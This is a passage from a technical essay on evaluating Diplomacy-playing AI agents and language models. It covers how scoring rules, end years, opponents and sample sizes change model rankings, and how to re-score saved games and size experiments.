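| DipNet, self-play version | Average of a running center count and a 34-point final reward | Outcome rates and TrueSkill | None given | One power against six copies of the imitator, no-press | 14.0% wins |
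| Diplodocus-High | Sum-of-squares, with a penalty for departing from human play | Sum-of-squares | Random, from 1909 | One agent against six people, no-press | 27% score, error 4 points |
| Richelieu | No numerical reward; memory from self-play | C-Diplo with 93 for a solo; outcome rates | None given | Three or four powers, Cicero plays the rest, full-press | 6.7–6.8% wins per power; Cicero 6.0–6.1% |
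| DipLLM | Values from search; rule behind them not given | Squares, apparently without a solo exception; outcome rates | None given | One power against six copies of another program, no-press | 23.0% score; Cicero 20.8% |
| SPIN-Bench, four-model game | None; off-the-shelf models | Centers and regions at the end | 20 years in related tests | Russia against three models with two powers each | o1: 17 centers without messages, 10 with them |

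### Training under one rule and testing under another

An agent trained on one scoring rule can make good decisions by that rule and still score poorly when tested under another. In the betrayal on the 13-13-8 board, for example, failure leaves the attacker with 9 centers, and we assume that success ends the game at 18-10-6. The table shows how likely success must be for the attack to break even under each measure.

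| Measure | Break-even chance of a solo |
|---|---|
| Win rate | 0% |
| DipNet's training reward | 24% |
| Sum-of-squares, solo takes all | 27% |
| Richelieu's C-Diplo | 30% |
| Squares without a solo exception | 43% |
| Centers at the end | 44% |

Suppose the attack has a 20 percent chance of success. An agent that has learned the usual sum-of-squares rule should stay loyal and score 42.0, because attacking would average only 36.3. If the testers count only wins, that agent scores nothing for staying loyal and ranks below an agent that always attacks, which wins one game in five.

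If training were perfect, an agent trained on the test's scoring rule would do at least as well against the same opponents as one trained on a different rule. Testing an agent under a rule it wasn't trained on can therefore understate what its training method could achieve. In practice, though, training on a different reward sometimes helps an agent learn. DipNet's running count, for example, gives feedback throughout the game, while a reward for winning arrives only at the end. A mismatch between the training and test rules is a reason to check how the agent plays under its own rule, but it doesn't show that the test was unfair.

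The length of the game can cause the same problem. Diplodocus takes the year as an input, and most of its training games stopped by the early 1910s. In a game that runs to 1925, it would face late positions that were rare in its training. It might also have learned to take a center in 1910 instead of preparing a larger attack for 1914. A low score in such a test could reflect the later end year as much as weak tactics.

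Even when the scoring rule for each game matches, the tournament as a whole may reward different play. One of the three experts who reviewed Diplodocus's games thought that Diplodocus-Low took too many risks for a tournament, and suspected that it did so because it played for its score in each game rather than for the tournament standings. Another expert called the same agent very weak, so the first expert's view is one opinion about its style.

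Bakhtin and colleagues gave their network the scoring system as an input with two settings, presumably draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring. An agent with this input could learn to play differently under each rule if its training included enough games under both. The equivalent for a language model is to state in the prompt which scoring rule the test uses.

### Which comparisons are sound

The safest comparisons are between agents that played the same opponents under the same scoring rule and end condition. The clearest are Diplodocus-High against DORA in the human tournament, and DipLLM against Cicero without search, where the 2.2-point gap is several times the reported error. Richelieu and Cicero also played in the same games, but their scores are too close to show which is stronger.

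Comparing results from different rows of the main table is much riskier because the opponents can differ. DipLLM won 22.3 percent of its games against opponents that included several much weaker programs. Richelieu won less than 7 percent, but it shared each board with Cicero and copies of itself. Even if a copy of Richelieu had won every game with a solo, its four copies would have averaged only 25 percent each.

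DipLLM and Richelieu each did slightly better than Cicero in their own tests, but these results don't show how the two would do against each other. Cicero won 20.5 percent of its games in DipLLM's test, where it played without messages or search, and about 6 percent in Richelieu's, where it negotiated.

The same caution applies to a leaderboard that publishes an average score without the end year or the value of a draw. It may still rank its own entrants fairly if they all played under the same conditions, but a 30 percent score on it could be better or worse than Diplodocus's 27 percent, and a reader would need the final boards to convert one into the other.

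## Testing whether a ranking of models survives another rule

An analyst who has the boards from a set of games can rescore them under any rule without new games. If the order of the models changes, the ranking depended on the original rule. An unchanged order doesn't rule this out, because the agents might have played differently if their prompts had stated another rule.

Re-scoring finished games detects only the ranking reversals that come from applying another formula to the same play. Suppose a model's prompt states that draws are shared equally, so the model leaves its ally's centers alone in the last autumn. Re-scoring the game by sum-of-squares gives the model a low score for its few centers, but it can't show how many the model would have taken if it had known they counted. Finding that out requires new games with the new rule in the prompt.

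### An invented example

Suppose two models, X and Y, play ten games each. X wins three solos in 1915 and loses the other seven games, with its last center falling in 1910. Y draws every game with 9 centers, while the other survivors have 12, 8 and 5. The table gives their average scores out of 100. The last two columns assume that play stops after 1910, when X has 14 centers and two opponents have 10 each in the three games X would go on to win. Y's boards are the same in 1910 as at the end.

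| Rule | X, full games | Y, full games | X, stopped at 1910 | Y, stopped at 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 30 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Sum-of-squares | 30 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Center-count, solo takes all | 30 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 26.5 |
| Center-count, losers keep points | 15.9 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 26.5 |

In the full games, X leads under the first four rules because a solo is worth 100 and Y's draw is worth less than 30. If losers keep their points, a solo with 18 centers is worth 52.9, and X would have to win half its games to match Y. The score that Duffy and colleagues used would also put Y ahead, by 34 to 22.9 in games that run to 1925, because X loses fifteen years of survival points each time it is eliminated.

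If play stops in 1910, Y leads under every rule that gives points for a draw, and solo-only scoring ties them. Stopping a year earlier can change the order again. Suppose that in 1909 X still has one center in each of its seven bad games, along with three other survivors, and its three good games already have only three survivors. Draw-size scoring then gives X an average of 27.5 points and Y 25. Under that rule, X leads if play stops in 1909, Y leads if it stops between 1910 and 1914, and X leads again from 1915, so comparing only 1909 with 1915 would hide the effect of the end year.

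### Re-scoring saved games

The experimenter should save all seven powers' supply center counts after every autumn turn, including those of powers that the tested model doesn't play, because most rules need them. The record should also include the year of any solo win or agreed draw, the model and prompt behind each power, and the end year if the agents knew it. Saving unit positions as well lets the experimenter later replay a turn.

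Before scoring the games, the analyst should test the scoring code on boards whose correct scores are known, such as a draw at 17-11-6 and a solo at 18-10-6. Small errors in the code can matter as much as the choice of rule. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined a test in which six parties bargain over a project. When the lead party's final offer was unreadable, the original code used that party's last readable offer instead, which inflated the results. The code also lowered the lead party's minimum acceptable score by ten points in every game, although the prompts offered ten extra points only for a unanimous deal.

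The analyst then scores every game under each rule at several end years. A solo win in 1908 also stands as the result for every later end year. This has a drawback under rules that let losers keep their points, because the saved game stops at the winner's eighteenth center, when the winner might have wanted to play on and collect more. Re-scoring also can't extend a game that the experimenter stopped in 1910.

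The analyst next estimates how much each ranking depends on luck by drawing ten games at random, with replacement, from X's ten, doing the same for Y, and recalculating both averages. This is repeated thousands of times. Y's results never vary in the example, but X has two or fewer solos in about 38 percent of these resamples. X then averages 20 points or less and falls behind Y under both draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring, so its lead under those rules depends on a single game. Y's lead when losers keep their points is more stable, holding in about 85 percent of resamples.

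Each draw must take a whole game, because the results of players in the same game affect one another, as do the results of successive years. This also keeps X's and Y's scores together if they played in the same games. If each model played every power equally often, the analyst should draw separately within each power to preserve that balance. The analyst should also score every resample under all the rules, so that differences between rules don't come from different selections of games.

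Seven rules and five end years give 35 rankings, and closely matched models will swap places in some of them by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose a main rule and end year before looking at the results. They can then report which pairs of models change order in the other rankings and how often each order appears in the resamples.

### What published results allow

In at least one published comparison, two programs switch places when the scoring rule changes. The main comparison in *DipLLM* includes DORA, which taught itself, and DNVI, a similar program that started by imitating human games. DNVI scored higher under the paper's version of sum-of-squares (6.6 percent to 5.7 percent), but DORA won more of its games (4.7 percent to 4.3 percent). Each figure has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. DNVI lost all its centers less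 often, which helped its score without adding wins. The order at the top is the same on both measures, with DipLLM ahead of Cicero.

The published table can't be fully re-scored because it leaves out the final boards. Under the usual sum-of-squares rule, every win would be worth 100 points. If winners averaged 75 percent of the sum of squares, that change would add 1.1 points to DNVI's score and 1.2 to DORA's, leaving DNVI ahead. But the usual rule also gives a program zero for any game another player wins, and the table doesn't show how many points each program would lose that way.

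Duffy and colleagues published average scores for twelve language models, and readers can't convert these averages to another scoring rule. But their conference version links to a dataset of results, which is the best starting point for re-scoring full-press games between language models. If the files contain yearly center counts for all seven powers, an analyst could test the whole ranking under other rules. France's counts alone would be enough for solo-only scoring, but not for draw-size or sum-of-squares scoring.

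A second possible source is Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a running league in which seven agents play the full-press game. If nobody solos before a turn limit, each player scores its share of the centers. The league table shows only ratings, which aren't enough to reconstruct the final boards. However, the site had reached round 475 and let visitors replay recent rounds, so an analyst could copy the final boards from the replays and re-score them. Each entry is a prompt for Claude, so re-scoring would test a ranking of prompts rather than models.

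Even a win rate sometimes needs re-scoring. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China, with 27 supply centers. A state wins by holding 14 of them or by having the most after 20 rounds. If the centers finish 6-5-4-4-4-2-2, the leader wins with fewer than a quarter of the board. Solo-only scoring with a target of 14 would give that leader nothing, and sum-of-squares would give it 30.8 points. Anyone re-scoring such games needs to know which kind of win each game produced.

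Human games are much more plentiful. *No Press Diplomacy Dataset* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the games used to train DipNet. An analyst can't use these games to rank language models, but could use them to test scoring code and measure how often two rules rank the same pair of players differently.

### Changing the rule in the prompt

To find out whether agents adapt to the scoring rule, the experimenter has to vary the rule in the prompt. In a crossed design, half the games might use a prompt with draw-size scoring and half a prompt with sum-of-squares. The experimenter then scores every game under both rules, which gives four results for each model, one for each combination of prompt rule and scoring rule.

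In the same invented example, suppose X plays the same way under both prompts. Y draws with 9 centers when the prompt describes draw-size scoring. When the prompt describes sum-of-squares scoring, Y attacks more in the final years and finishes half its games with 12 centers and half with 9, with the board still split 12-9-8-5.

| Rule in the prompt | Scored by draw-size | Scored by sum-of-squares |
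|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | X 30, Y 25 | X 30, Y 25.8 |
| Sum-of-squares | X 30, Y 25 | X 30, Y 35.8 |

Y leads only when the prompt and the score both use sum-of-squares. An analyst who re-scored only the games in the first row would find X ahead under both rules and might conclude that the ranking doesn't depend on the rule. Each row scores the same games under both rules, so comparing results across a row shows the effect of the formula, while comparing them down a column shows how changing the prompt affected play.

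*Welfare Diplomacy* shows why both comparisons matter. Players in the standard game normally keep about as many units as centers, so re-scoring it by welfare points, which count only centers without units, would give everybody close to zero and would not measure how well the models disarm when disarming earns points. The paper's count of captured centers has the same meaning under either objective, and an experimenter can use a similar common measure in a crossed design. For example, players in the league run by Softmax can attach promises that software can check to their messages, and the site records each broken promise as a stab, so no other language model has to judge who broke one.

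The seats and opponents have to stay the same under both rules. Duffy and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but with restraint against stronger ones. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, until Italy pulled back its armies. France then invaded anyway. If opponents were stronger in the sum-of-squares games, the experimenter could easily mistake Kimi-K2's restraint for an effect of the rule.

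An experimenter who keeps the same opponents still has to decide whether to change their prompts. If only the tested model gets the new rule, the comparison isolates its response, but the players now have different goals. If all seven get it, the games are closer to a real tournament, but part of the change in results may come from the other six. Running three sets of games can separate these effects. In the first, all seven players get draw-size scoring in their prompts. In the second, only the tested model's prompt changes to sum-of-squares, and in the third, all seven do. Any statement in a prompt about the other players' instructions has to be true in each set.

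A finding may also hold for one version of the game but not another. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three models on five versions of the bargaining test, with different stories and point values, and found that the models' relative performance was inconsistent across versions. They concluded that the evidence didn't support using the test for objective comparisons. Anyone who finds that a Diplomacy ranking survives a new scoring rule should therefore report the opponents, seats and end year used.

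### How many games to play

Solos are rare enough that a small experiment can miss even a large change. Suppose a model wins 15 percent of its games under one prompt and 30 percent under another. Experimenters usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80 percent power, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the two solo rates are p and q, the number of games needed under each prompt is approximately

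7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With 15 and 30 percent, this is 7.85 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118 games. A slightly more exact calculation, which the table uses, gives 121. To cover all seven powers equally, the experimenter could play 126 games under each prompt, 18 for each power.

| Solo rates | Games under each prompt |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 15% and 30% | 121 |
| 30% and 45% | 163 |
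| 30% and 90% | 10 |

The last row matches the jump from 3 wins in 10 to 9 in 10 that Duffy and colleagues got by rewriting their prompts. Ten games under each prompt were enough to detect an effect that large. With 20 games under each prompt, the number they played per model in the main comparison, the chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 percent would be only about one in five.

The standard for published work has often been lower. Meta AI tested Cicero in 40 games against 82 people and reports that it scored more than twice its opponents' average. That was enough games to show a large advantage over those players, but 40 games under each of two prompts would have less than a 40 percent chance of detecting the rise from 15 to 30 percent. The comparison in *Welfare Diplomacy* used only five games per condition, because most games needed more than three million tokens of prompt text.

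Comparing models by average score can take fewer games than comparing them by solo rate, but closely ranked models are still hard to separate. The margins of error that Duffy and colleagues give imply that scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation of about 7 points for o3 and 8 for Kimi-K2. Detecting a true gap of three points would take about 106 games for each model, and detecting the 0.65-point gap they observed would take about 2,250. Their 20 games with o3 cost $250, so at that price 2,250 games with o3 alone would cost about $28,000. It would be more sensible to report the two models as tied.

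To show that a new rule changes the ranking of two models, an experimenter has to compare how much each model's win rate changes. Suppose models X and Y both win 15 percent of their games under the first prompt, and under the second X wins 30 percent while Y stays at 15 percent. Testing whether X's rise is larger than Y's takes about 207 games for each model under each prompt, or about 830 in all.

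Counting promises instead of games doesn't avoid this problem. A model may make a hundred promises in one game, but they involve the same allies and quarrels. If the correlation between the outcomes of promises in the same game is 0.1, a hundred promises carry about as much information as nine independent ones, because the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1). Playing more games therefore usually helps more than collecting more messages per game.

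### Measuring progress during a game

Another way to get more information from each game is to estimate, after each game year, every player's chance of winning. When play stops in 1910, solo-only scoring gives X nothing for its three strong positions. If an estimator gives X a 60 percent chance of a solo in each of them and none in the games it has lost, its average is 18. If Y has a 3 percent chance in every game, its average is 3. This puts X ahead, as it would be if the games continued.

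Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, tested this approach in Civilization V, a strategy game that lasts hundreds of turns. They ran 307 eight-player games with seven language models, and added games between other programs to help train the estimators. The estimator they chose uses 23 features of the current position, such as technology and military strength, along with how far the game has progressed. On every turn, it predicts each player's chance of winning the game. They averaged these predictions over each game, giving later turns more weight, and used the averages to rate the models.

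To check the estimator, they measured how often it gave an eventual winner a higher chance of winning than a player who didn't win. It did so 86.5 percent of the time on games left out of its training, compared with 82.5 percent for an estimator based on Civilization's running score. The running score worked reasonably well only for wins by conquest. Every Diplomacy win is by conquest, but center counts have a similar weakness, because a player with 14 centers may be in a winning position or may already be blocked by a stalemate line.

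Averaging over a game also measures something different from winning. In 26.5 percent of the 551 games used to build the estimators, the winner did not have the highest average. Chen and colleagues adjusted those games to put the winner first. Removing the adjustment left the top ten unchanged but swapped some adjacent places lower down. In Diplomacy, an average like this would favor a player who leads for years and then stalls over one who stays small and wins late. Using only the final year's estimate avoids that.

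Ratings based on these estimates still took 20 to 30 games to settle in some cases and 50 to 60 in others. One version of Qwen-3.5 was rated about 1550 after a few strong games, then fell to around 1425. That drop of about 125 points is far larger than the 12-point range among the four highest-rated language-model entries.

Using an estimator also means assuming that future players will resemble those in its training data. When Chen and colleagues separated language models from other players for training and testing, the best estimator's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 84.4 percent. The problem could be worse in Diplomacy. An estimator trained on human no-press games would learn how people finish a won position without messages, but a language model with the same 14 centers might not be able to finish it, or its opponents might not be able to hold a line. In the first case, the estimate would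 credit the model with solos it couldn't complete.

If agents play to survive because their prompt rewards draws, an estimator trained on their games will give leaders a low chance of a solo, which may be too low for agents whose prompt rewards only solos. Ranking models by their chance of a solo is also a form of solo-only scoring, so an experimenter who uses sum-of-squares should train the estimator to predict the final sum-of-squares score instead.

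Yearly center gains are a simpler measure and need no estimator. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses both these gains and final wins to study messages in human games. Players who discussed moves, built rapport or used any of six other tactics tended to gain more centers that year, and eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers. Yearly gains help connect messages to what happened soon afterwards. For ranking models, they add nothing to a final center count, because a player's yearly gains over a whole game add up to its final centers minus its starting centers.

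Before using estimated chances in a ranking, an experimenter should check them against games that the estimator hasn't seen. For example, about 30 percent of the positions that it gives a 30 percent chance of a solo should end in one. This should hold for each model and each prompt separately, since errors that favor one model would change the ranking. The check requires playing at least some games to the end, including some that looked lost or deadlocked at the point where the other games were stopped.
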